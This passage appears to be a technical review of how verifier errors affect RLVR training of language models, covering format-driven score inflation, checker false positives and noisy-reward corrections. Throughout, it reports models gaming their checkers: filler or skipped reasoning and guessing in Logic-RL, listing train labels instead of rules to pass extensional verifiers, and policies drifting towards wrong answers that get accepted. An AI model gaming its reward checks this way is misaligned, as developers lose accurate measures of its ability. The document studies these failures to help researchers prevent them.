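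*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used a strict reward without a penalty. A response earned 1 if the text inside its answer tags exactly matched the reference, and 0 otherwise. With a prompt designed to elicit the format, the base model was already likely to produce well-formatted responses, and it quickly learned the format from the correctness reward alone. How much strict checking hinders exploration therefore depends on how often the model initially uses the format, which a developer can measure before training.

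If the starting rate is too low, a developer could first teach the format by imitation. Zeng and colleagues tried imitation before reinforcement learning on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, using about 15,000 short worked solutions. Accuracy improved at first but peaked lower than it did without imitation, and 500 steps of imitation lowered the peak more than 100 steps did. The model had copied whole solutions as well as their format, so the solutions' short reasoning may have caused the problem. A few examples that taught only how to box the answer might do less harm.

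### When learning the format looks like learning to reason

Strict scoring can also exaggerate what training has achieved, as the tag rule did in the small GSM8K experiment.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, using models that other developers had trained on mathematics. On a question about a runner's average speed from the science test ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B answered "B) 5 m/s" in plain text, while the version from *SimpleRL-Zoo* boxed the letter B. On 500 questions from that test, training raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only boxes. The gain was 9.8 points when Lyu scored the same responses with an extractor that also reads answers in the text.

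Even 9.8 points probably overstates the gain. Lyu's extractor missed some options that the untrained model had written out on a line of their own. Alibaba's extractor for Qwen2.5-Math found many of these, and the gain measured with it was 1.0 point.

Lyu pooled similar comparisons for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests. The average gain was 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor and 22.5 with public extractors, so by this measure 82% of the gain with public extractors came from the format. Lyu included only comparisons in which that gain was clearly positive. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowered the share to 75%. When language models read the full responses in place of Lyu's extractor, the share was 77%.

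These figures don't apply to RLVR in general. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the models boxed at least 96% of their readable answers before and after training, so extractors that read only boxes showed almost no gain from format. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained using DAPO, format accounted for only 2.1% of the gain on the multiple-choice tests (95% confidence interval: −18.5% to 19.9%). The untrained version of that model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu also applied some extractors to tests for which the extractors' developers don't use them, so the 82% is not an estimate for published results.

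#### Rewording the prompt

The effect can be large on mathematics too if the untrained model often misses the required format. Chang and colleagues scored responses to GSM8K with a strict parser, which accepts only an answer after hash signs, and a lenient one, which falls back on the last number. The table shows the results before and after 100 steps of GRPO.

| Model and prompt | Strict score, before and after | Change in lenient score |
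|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, default prompt | 11.1 → 75.4 | +4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rephrased prompt | 54.4 → 74.5 | +3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, default prompt | 10.2 → 41.5 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, rephrased prompt | 36.9 → 40.3 | +1.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B, default prompt | 65.6 → 85.4 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default prompt | 77.7 → 91.6 | −0.2 |

Rephrasing the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score by 43 points, about two thirds of what training achieved under the default prompt. Most of the gain from training came from the reward's format requirement. When Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers without requiring the hash signs, training raised the strict score by 7.33 points instead of 62.68.

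The lenient reader could understate progress, since the last number in an untrained model's response may match the reference by accident. But the gains measured with Math-Verify were similar in size to the lenient reader's. In three settings, people also judged which answer each response gave as final, and the accuracy of these answers rose by less than the strict scores did. Chang and colleagues note that their results do not rule out some real improvement in mathematics.

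#### Rewarding the box alone

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for any response that contained a boxed expression, whether or not it was correct. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, nearly half of the 29.1 points gained with rewards based on correct answers. The gain from the format reward was given as 16.4 points in an earlier version of the abstract, which Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote in an essay criticising several papers' baseline scores.

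The simplest explanation is that the untrained model could already solve many of the problems but often failed to box its answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* supports this, reporting that the same model scored 63.6% on MATH-500 before training and 80.2% afterwards. If Shao and colleagues had started from 63.6%, their 29.1-point gain would have taken the model to 92.7%, which seems unlikely. Their baseline was therefore probably much lower, leaving more room for gains from formatting.

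Formatting can't easily explain everything, because Shao and colleagues found a larger gain of 21.4 points with random rewards, which favour no particular format. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this gain to the GRPO term that limits changes in a token's probability. In that account, the limit has a bias that strengthens the model's existing behaviour, even when the rewards contain no information.

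The results also depend heavily on the model family. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. One possible reason is contamination, meaning that the model's earlier training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.60% of MATH-500, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi add that other researchers dispute the clipping explanation and have found gains on some models outside the Qwen family, so the question remains open.

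*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test on newly generated arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not have seen. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but with random or incorrect rewards it either stayed at its starting level or made small, unstable gains, which the paper attributes to learning the format.

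## Wrong answers that policies learn to get accepted

A checker's false positive rate can rise during training even if its code stays the same. Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are correct, 2% are wrong but accepted, and 58% are wrong and rejected. The checker accepts 2 of every 60 wrong answers, so its false positive rate is 3.3%. Training then makes accepted answers more probable, whether or not they are correct. If correct answers and accepted wrong answers both become twice as common, the shares become 80%, 4% and 16%. The checker now accepts 4 of every 20 wrong answers, so its false positive rate is 20%.

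### How training selects accepted errors

In this example, 4.8% of the accepted responses are wrong both before and after training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a known result to show when the share stays constant. If training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy gives response y to problem x with probability

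π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r/β)

where π_ref is the starting model and r is the reward. A correct answer and an accepted wrong answer to the same problem earn the same reward, so both become more probable by the same factor and neither gains on the other.

Real training takes a limited number of small steps, often with a weak penalty or none, so the share of accepted responses that are wrong can change. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) describe this change using that share, q, and the probability that the checker accepts a response, p. The average reward is p, and if the checker never rejects a correct answer, accuracy is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the average reward rises by 10 percentage points, but accuracy falls from 45% to 42%.

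They also identify a feedback loop. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to q, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common, other things being equal. In a small simulation, accuracy rose throughout when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell throughout when it started at 0.5.

A policy can start exploiting a checker's flaw by chance, without recognising the flaw or intending to exploit it. Suppose 1% of its responses to a problem it can't solve are wrong but accepted. About 8% of groups of eight responses will then contain such an error, usually just one, and GRPO will strongly reinforce it because the other seven responses get no reward. The policy produces no correct responses to this problem that could be reinforced instead, so exploits are especially likely to start on hard problems.

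Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if it depends on a property of the response that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. False positives caused by a trick that works on every problem can meet this definition. The policy can't learn a trick from a checker that accepts one wrong answer in a thousand at random, because nothing in the response caused the error.

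Developers can't find accepted errors by studying the training record. Moya and colleagues prove that, if the checker never rejects a correct response, the full record of prompts, responses and verdicts has the same probability distribution whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. Someone has to judge the accepted responses by another method. Moya and colleagues did this in a test with a deliberately flawed checker, which accepted 99.4% of the trained model's responses although only 2.2% were correct.

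### Format shortcuts in Logic-RL

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver has to work out which. They prompted the model to reason inside one pair of tags and give its answer inside another, and used a rule-based reward that checked both the format and the answer.

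Under early, looser versions of the format rules, they saw the model:

- skip the reasoning section, or put its reasoning inside the answer tags
- guess repeatedly
- add irrelevant text to its answer
- return to reasoning after it had answered
- fill the reasoning section by repeating the question or writing "thinking process here"

They also list correct answers that the extractor couldn't parse because of how the model arranged them. These seem to belong with false rejections, since the policy gains nothing from an answer the checker misses.

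Many of these responses could still end in a correct answer, but they count as exploits because Xie and colleagues wanted to reward worked reasoning as well as correct answers. Guessing can also earn the answer reward. A puzzle with three characters has eight possible solutions, so a random guess is right one time in eight.

Xie and colleagues tightened the rules each time they found a new shortcut. In the final version, each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the conclusion had to be readable, and the reasoning section had to contain actual reasoning. A response scored 1 for correct format and −1 otherwise. It also scored 2 for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing or unparseable one. The total was therefore 3 for a well-formed correct response, −0.5 for a well-formed wrong one, and −3 for a malformed one with no readable answer.

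A program can easily count tags and check their order. Testing for genuine reasoning is much harder, and a policy could pass any simple test by writing plausible filler.

After training under these rules, the model's average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than in any training puzzle, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. The model also improved on competition mathematics. Relative to its starting scores, it gained 125% on AIME problems and 38% on problems from the AMC, an easier American competition.

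These results show that a policy can learn well under a strict format check, but not that the check was necessary. Xie and colleagues base their list of shortcuts and their description of the final reward as "nearly unhackable" on monitoring the model's outputs, and they don't report how often the shortcuts occurred. Their controlled comparisons vary the training algorithm, the order of the puzzles and the starting model, but not the format check. An ablation could test its effect by training the same model under the loose and strict rules and counting the shortcuts in each run.

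The strict format also caused problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another model tested, which tended to write blocks of Python code that broke the format. Penalising this didn't fully stop it.

*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) addresses two similar shortcuts in multiple-choice medical questions. In one, the reasoning section only names a treatment, without giving a reason for it. In the other, the model reasons outside the required tags. Tarek and Beheshti penalise the first by measuring how closely the reasoning section resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the second by counting the words before the reasoning tag. They report less reward hacking than in their baselines, with good accuracy.

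A policy could avoid the penalty from their similarity test by rewording an empty reasoning section. Their formula for the main reward covers only three of the four possible cases. It gives 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. It doesn't give a value for a correct answer in the wrong format, the case where strict and lenient checkers differ.

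### Labels instead of rules

A policy can also avoid the task while following the required format. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a short logical rule that explains the labels. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model could instead answer that train0 goes east and train1 goes west.

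An *extensional* checker applies the answer to the listed trains and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. It accepts both answers, although the second contains no rule.

Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails a second, *isomorphic* one, which renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other attributes. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more.

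They tested 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 1,000 tasks each, divided into four levels of difficulty. The table shows results first for the models they know or presume were trained with RLVR, then for the rest.

| Model | Hard tasks solved with a general rule | Shortcuts on 250 hard tasks | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks | Answers with valid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 | 100% |
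| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 | 93% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 | 98% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 368 | 99% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 | 98% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0–14% | 0 | 0 | 47–100% |

The eight models in the last row are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.5 Preview, the chat version of GPT-5, and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral-3.

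GPT-5 Nano listed labels on 74% of the hard tasks and found a general rule on 3%. The extensional checker alone would have scored it at about 77%, above GPT-5's 50%, so the false positives would have reversed the ranking of the two models.

Some of the shortcut answers just listed the eastbound trains. Others were written as a general rule but named individual cars, so that a train counted as eastbound if it had any of them. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may also create pressure to conceal the exploit. However, the prompt asked for a rule, so a model could produce answers of the second kind only to meet that requirement.

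#### Is RLVR the cause?

Helff and colleagues describe the shortcut as specific to models trained with RLVR, but the comparison between models supports this only moderately. GPT-5 Nano produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, and three of the eight RLVR rows have none. OpenAI hasn't published full details of how it trained its models, so classifying them as RLVR-trained is partly a presumption.

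The amount of reasoning also differed between the two groups. Every configuration that used shortcuts generated at least 4.9 million tokens over the benchmark, while no model without RLVR generated more than 3.5 million. At low effort, GPT-5 Mini generated 1.2 million tokens and used no shortcuts. Longer reasoning could therefore explain part of the difference in shortcut use, but not all of it, because OLMo-3 32B generated 16 million tokens without using a shortcut.

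Better evidence comes from OLMo, a family of models whose training is public. OLMo-3.1 32B received more RLVR than OLMo-3 32B under the same setup, and it took shortcuts on 13 tasks, compared with 0 for OLMo-3. That is only 1.3% of the tasks, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. They used the extensional checker to reward one copy and the isomorphic checker to reward the other, and kept everything else the same. The maximum reward was 10.

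In the run that used the extensional checker as the reward, both checkers scored the responses. The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the run that used the isomorphic checker as the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

This comparison isolates the effect of the checker and shows that a weak check can be enough to produce the shortcut. A short pilot run can mislead, since a developer who stopped at step 200 would have seen almost no difference between the two scores. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of task, with a single run for each checker.

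#### Why strict parsing would not help

Rejecting unparseable answers would not have removed these shortcuts. GPT-5 Nano's answers had valid syntax 99% of the time, and a list of labels is a logic program that appears in the required place and that the checker can read and run correctly. The error is in the specification, which tests whether an answer reproduces the given labels, although the task was to find a rule that explains them.

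A stricter grammar would help a little. If the checker required every answer to be a rule about trains in general, it would reject a plain list. It would still accept a list rewritten as a rule that names individual cars, so a policy could earn the same reward by changing the form of its answer. The isomorphic checker rewards neither form because it tests whether the answer depends on the names.

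### Natural errors in a code test suite

A flawed checker doesn't always produce this kind of growth. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring false positives in the tests for MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, so a wrong program can easily pass them all. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per problem.

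Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model using GRPO on 250 problems. One group earned its reward from the original "leaky" tests and the other from the extra tests in the "hardened" suite. Both groups used the same problems and settings, with five random seeds and 400 steps each. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance, counting an accuracy loss of up to 1.5 percentage points as harmless.

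The leaky group earned 8.37 points more reward during training. When both groups were graded with extra tests on 292 problems that neither had trained on, the hardened group scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The one-sided upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, half the margin. The extra reward was therefore a misleading measure of the model's progress but had little measurable effect on its ability.

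#### Why the errors did not spread

The share of rewarded programs that were wrong barely changed during training, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. Zhang found that the models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training. An audit of 16 responses per problem from the untrained model predicted which problems would later have wrong code rewarded, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

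This resembles the section's opening example, in which training makes accepted errors more common without raising their share of accepted responses. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so GRPO doesn't directly favour the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. Training rewarded only wrong code in those groups, yet their share didn't grow.

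Zhang then ran 800 steps with two other small models, one from DeepSeek and one Llama model from Meta, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence against growth over that period, but the Llama test could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points.

#### How reassuring the result is

Some of the 8.37 points of extra reward went to correct code. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong (95% confidence interval: 36.4% to 60.5%). The rest failed mainly for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test or an input that the problem didn't allow, so the "hardened" suite itself rejected some correct programs.

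The margin is also large compared with the models' gains from training. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on unseen MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, a second set of programming problems. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain. A model that changes so little in training has little chance to learn an exploit, so the result doesn't rule out more harm in longer runs or larger models. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of this size and runs of this length.

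An average can also hide losses on particular kinds of problem. On unseen problems whose original tests were weak, the leaky group of Qwen models did 1.6 points worse than the hardened group. Among the DeepSeek models, the leaky group did 1.4 points better, so the evidence of damage is weak.

### From code to mathematics

A model can earn the reward on any train task with the same exploit, listing labels. But a Python program that mishandles one unusual input passes only because the tests for that problem omit that input, and the same mistake may fail on the next problem.

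Li and colleagues propose that this difference explains why some studies find growing exploitation and others don't. A policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so a wrong answer becomes more likely on all problems each time the checker accepts it on one, and less likely each time the checker rejects it. In a toy multiplication task with planted errors, the share of accepted responses that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5% when the checker accepted a given wrong answer on only one of 64 problems, but averaged 16% when it did so on all 64. The 16% figure varied widely between runs and may not be a real increase. Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis in a full-sized model by varying how many problems an exploit works on.

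Rule-based mathematics checkers start with fewer false positives than Zhang's test suite. About 15% of the programs that passed Zhang's original tests before training failed the extra ones, whereas, according to Gupta and Joshi's figures, at most 1% of the answers that mathematics checkers accept are wrong. If the mathematics checkers' errors are confined to individual problems, like the off-by-one answers that pass only when the reference is large, Zhang's result suggests they will do little harm.

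Other errors come from rules that the checker applies to every problem. For instance, a policy could exploit the last-number fallback by ending each response with the number most likely to match. The small GSM8K experiment showed no sign of this, but it was a weak test. These errors resemble the shortcut on the train tasks, and high precision before training does little to protect against them. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how much audits before training understate exploitable errors.

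### Which exploits strict parsing blocks

Strict parsing removes exploits that depend on the checker choosing or repairing an answer, but it has little effect when the policy gives one readable answer and the checker tests the wrong thing.

| Exploit | Under strict parsing | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| A stray number in the working matches the reference | Blocked | Extraction |
| The response lists several answers, one of them correct | Blocked if the checker rejects every conflicting answer | Extraction |
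| Deleting a "unit" makes a wrong expression match | Blocked if the checker doesn't repair answers | Normalisation |
| A wrong whole number falls within the tolerance | Open | Comparison |
| The policy copies an unsimplified expression from the question | Open | Comparison |
| The policy lists labels instead of giving a rule | Open | Specification |
| Filler takes the place of reasoning | Open, unless a separate check detects it | Specification |
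| Faulty reasoning ends in the correct answer | Open | Specification |

The last exploit can work even when the final answer is correct. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests a checker that looks only at outcomes, in a setting where a program can also determine the true reason for each decision. Given a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one, the checker chose wrongly 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. A mathematics checker that reads only the boxed answer has the same limitation.

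## What the two kinds of error do to training

A checker that cannot parse a degree sign rejects every answer that contains one. This error is *systematic*, meaning that it depends on something in the response. The policy can learn to avoid such errors, or to trigger them when they increase its reward. A *random* error occurs with a probability that depends only on whether the response is correct. Checkers with fixed rules make mostly systematic errors, but much of the theory concerns random ones because they are easier to analyse.

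### Random errors and Youden's J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors change the speed of learning under GRPO. Take a single problem that the policy gets wrong with probability p. The checker accepts correct responses at its true positive rate, TPR, and wrong ones at its false positive rate, FPR. The average reward is then

q = (1 − p) · TPR + p · FPR

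Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation σ is √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a large group, the average advantage is therefore (TPR − q)/σ for a correct response and (FPR − q)/σ for a wrong one. Subtracting the second from the first cancels q and leaves

(TPR − FPR) / σ = J / σ

J is Youden's J, a statistic proposed for rating medical tests. A checker that accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

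In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong one, the probability of a wrong response changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. The last factor is zero if the policy always or never solves the problem and positive otherwise, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, the policy improves. If J is 0, the checker accepts correct and wrong responses equally often and the policy drifts. If J is negative, the checker accepts wrong responses more often and training makes the policy worse.

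#### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping some of the unit-test verdicts. They used groups of eight, trained for 1,410 steps and repeated each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
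|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Accuracy moves in the expected direction in every row, but the last change is larger than the theory implies, since a J of −0.1 should move accuracy more slowly than a J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written longer responses that ran past the token limit. The training software scores such responses as 0, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

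The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues connect this to their analysis of late training, where mistakes disappear faster if the checker has no false negatives. But that analysis implies that the run with only false positives should have done better, and it did worse.

The σ in the formula is a better explanation. For a policy that solves 13% of its problems, a checker with a false positive rate of 0.7 accepts about 74% of all responses, while one with a false negative rate of 0.7 accepts about 4%. The second checker's rewards vary less, so dividing by σ enlarges its updates more. If all the problems were equally hard, learning would start out about 2.3 times as fast with the second checker. With groups of eight responses, it would be only about 1.25 times as fast, because the second checker would reward no responses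 in most groups.

On problems that the policy usually solves, however, the same formula implies that false negatives slow learning more than false positives do. A developer could therefore tolerate many false negatives early in training but find that they slow learning more later.

#### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is positive, random errors slow the policy's learning but don't change where it ends up. They estimate that training needs about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. Their experiment can't confirm that the final result is the same, because all the curves with a positive J were still rising when training stopped. They say they remain agnostic about where the curves would end.

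The theory also assumes that there is no penalty for moving away from a reference model. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that a smaller J moves this balance towards the reference model. Random errors then lower the final accuracy, however long training lasts.

### What J leaves out

In the small GSM8K audit, J is 0.964 − 0.158 = 0.81 for the any-occurrence rule, 0.914 − 0.014 = 0.90 for the last-number rule, and 0.314 − 0.006 = 0.31 for the required tag. By this measure, the last-number rule is the best reward, and a policy trained with the tag rule would need about three times as many steps as one trained with the last-number rule.

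These values describe the untrained model. The policy trained with the tag rule learned to write tags about twice as often. If the share of correct responses that the rule accepted rose in proportion, J rose to about 0.66. J could fall for the any-occurrence rule, since a policy that learns to list several numbers raises the rule's false positive rate. The training runs in that experiment didn't follow the ranking, but they were too small to be strong evidence against it.

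J also gives both kinds of error the same weight. The invented strict and lenient checkers from the start of this report have J values of 0.89 and 0.88, although the lenient one accepts ten times as many wrong responses. Rating them as nearly equal is roughly right if the errors are random, but the lenient checker could be much worse if the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

J can also be negative on some problems even when its average is high. If a parser reads the reference 1/3 as 3, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong answer 3. Training on that problem pushes the policy towards 3, even if J is 0.95 across the dataset.

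### The checker as a noisy channel

If a developer knows how often the checker errs, the training algorithm can try to compensate. Cai and colleagues treat the checker as a noisy channel, a term from communications for a link that randomly corrupts some of what passes through it. The true reward, 1 or 0, goes in. The channel turns a 0 into a 1 with probability ρ₀, the false positive rate, and a 1 into a 0 with probability ρ₁, the false negative rate. The average observed reward is

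J · (true reward) + ρ₀, where J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

This is the same J as before. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections.

The *backward* correction reverses the channel. It needs both error rates and replaces each observed reward with

(observed reward − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With a false positive rate of ρ₀ = 0.1 and a false negative rate of ρ₁ = 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. The checker accepts 80% of correct responses, so their corrected rewards average 1. It accepts 10% of wrong responses, so theirs average 0. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the errors cancel out over many responses. When J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ is small, dividing by it makes the corrected rewards very large, and training becomes unstable.

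The *forward* correction needs only the false negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the update for an accepted response by ρ₁ and the update for a rejected one by ρ₁ − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The weights average 0 for correct responses and −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. On average, training then discourages wrong responses and neither encourages nor discourages correct ones, which raises the relative probability of the correct ones.

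#### Why GRPO would cancel the corrections

Both corrections change the two possible rewards to two other numbers. GRPO's normalisation would give either new pair the same advantages as the original rewards, so Cai and colleagues replace it with a fixed or slowly changing scale.

This makes it harder to tell what produces the benefit. The forward weights equal the observed reward minus a constant (0.8 in the example), and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update in the simple version of the algorithm. When errors are random, uncorrected rewards already point in the right direction, as Rad and colleagues also found. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the constant matters only because of finite batches, clipping and penalties in real training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change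 in the learning rate.

The main experiment with artificial noise compares no training, clean rewards, noisy rewards and the two corrections. A run with noisy rewards and the new scaling, but no correction, would help separate the effect of the scaling from that of the corrections.

#### Results with artificial errors

With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the backward and forward corrections both brought average scores on six mathematics benchmarks close to those from clean rewards. Cai and colleagues also tested a checker whose false negative rate depended on the answer's format. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals or answers without a box, and it accepted 20% of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 before training. Training with the uncorrected rewards lowered its average to 17.6, while training with the backward correction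 raised it to 31.2 and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9.

According to Rad and colleagues' theory, the policy should have improved slowly without correction, since J was 0.75 for the standard formats and 0.35 for the others, but it got worse. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B, lost general ability when Cai and colleagues trained it with uncorrected noisy rewards. Its score on ARC-Challenge, the science test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9, whereas with the forward correction it was 74.2. Such broad damage suggests that the uncorrected runs had become unstable.

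#### Results with a real checker

In real training the error rates are unknown. Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate by sending a random tenth of the rejected responses to TinyV, the small model that rechecks rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,000 responses, and TinyV finds 5 correct answers among 60 of the 600 rejected ones. That implies about 50 false negatives among the 600, and a false negative rate of 50 / (400 + 50), or about 11%.

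The estimate assumes that every accepted response is correct, which is often nearly true for rule-based checkers. On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues counted 52 false negatives and no false positives in 500 responses. If 400 of the 500 were correct, the false negative rate, which the correction needs, would be 13%. The other 100 would be wrong, and finding no false positives among them would still be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%.

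The table gives average scores on the six benchmarks. The judge in the third column is a language model that supplies the reward on its own.

| Model | Untrained | Language-model judge | Rule-based checker | Rule-based checker with rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 49.6 | 50.8 | 53.2 |
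| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 29.6 | 41.1 | 43.1 |

Compared with the rule-based checker alone, the correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points, far less than it did with artificial noise. The choice of checker mattered more. The judge did worse than the rules for all four models and left Llama below its starting score. According to Gupta and Joshi, the language-model verifier that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, both worse than the rules. The comparison therefore shows how much a poor checker hurts training, but not how much of that harm comes from leniency.

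### Errors that the policy can learn

In a May 2026 paper, Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by planting each in an otherwise perfect checker. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with three to six terms and up to six decimal places. A program can compute the exact answer, so they could track both the policy's true accuracy and its reward throughout training.

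Two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, were trained for 500 steps with the algorithm from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four responses to each of 64 new problems. The difficulty was set so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect checker.

Some planted errors were random and others were systematic. For systematic false negatives, the checker rejected correct answers either in responses that contained `\[`, the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula, or in responses that lacked it. For systematic false positives, it accepted either any response that contained a certain word or any answer within a certain relative error of the right one. The table gives the trained models' average accuracy on 500 new problems.

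| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Randomly rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Randomly rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in responses with `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in responses without `\[` | 85.1 | 84.6 |
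| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

#### Delay

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors and systematic false negatives delay training, so accuracy rises more slowly but eventually reaches a similar level. This fits Qwen well, since every run with these errors ended within 3.5 points of the run with a perfect checker. It fits OLMo less well. When the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random, OLMo ended 13.5 points behind the perfect-checker run, and below the run in which the checker accepted half of its wrong answers. A longer run might have closed the gap, but 500 steps may not be enough to tell whether training was slower or permanently worse.

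The most extreme false negatives came from a checker that rejected every answer in English, so almost all correct answers failed at first. Both models soon began producing responses that passed, and their accuracy then rose, although later than with the milder errors.

#### Plateau

When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, so most groups had no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. Accuracy didn't fall, because getting close to the right answer takes much the same work as getting it exactly right.

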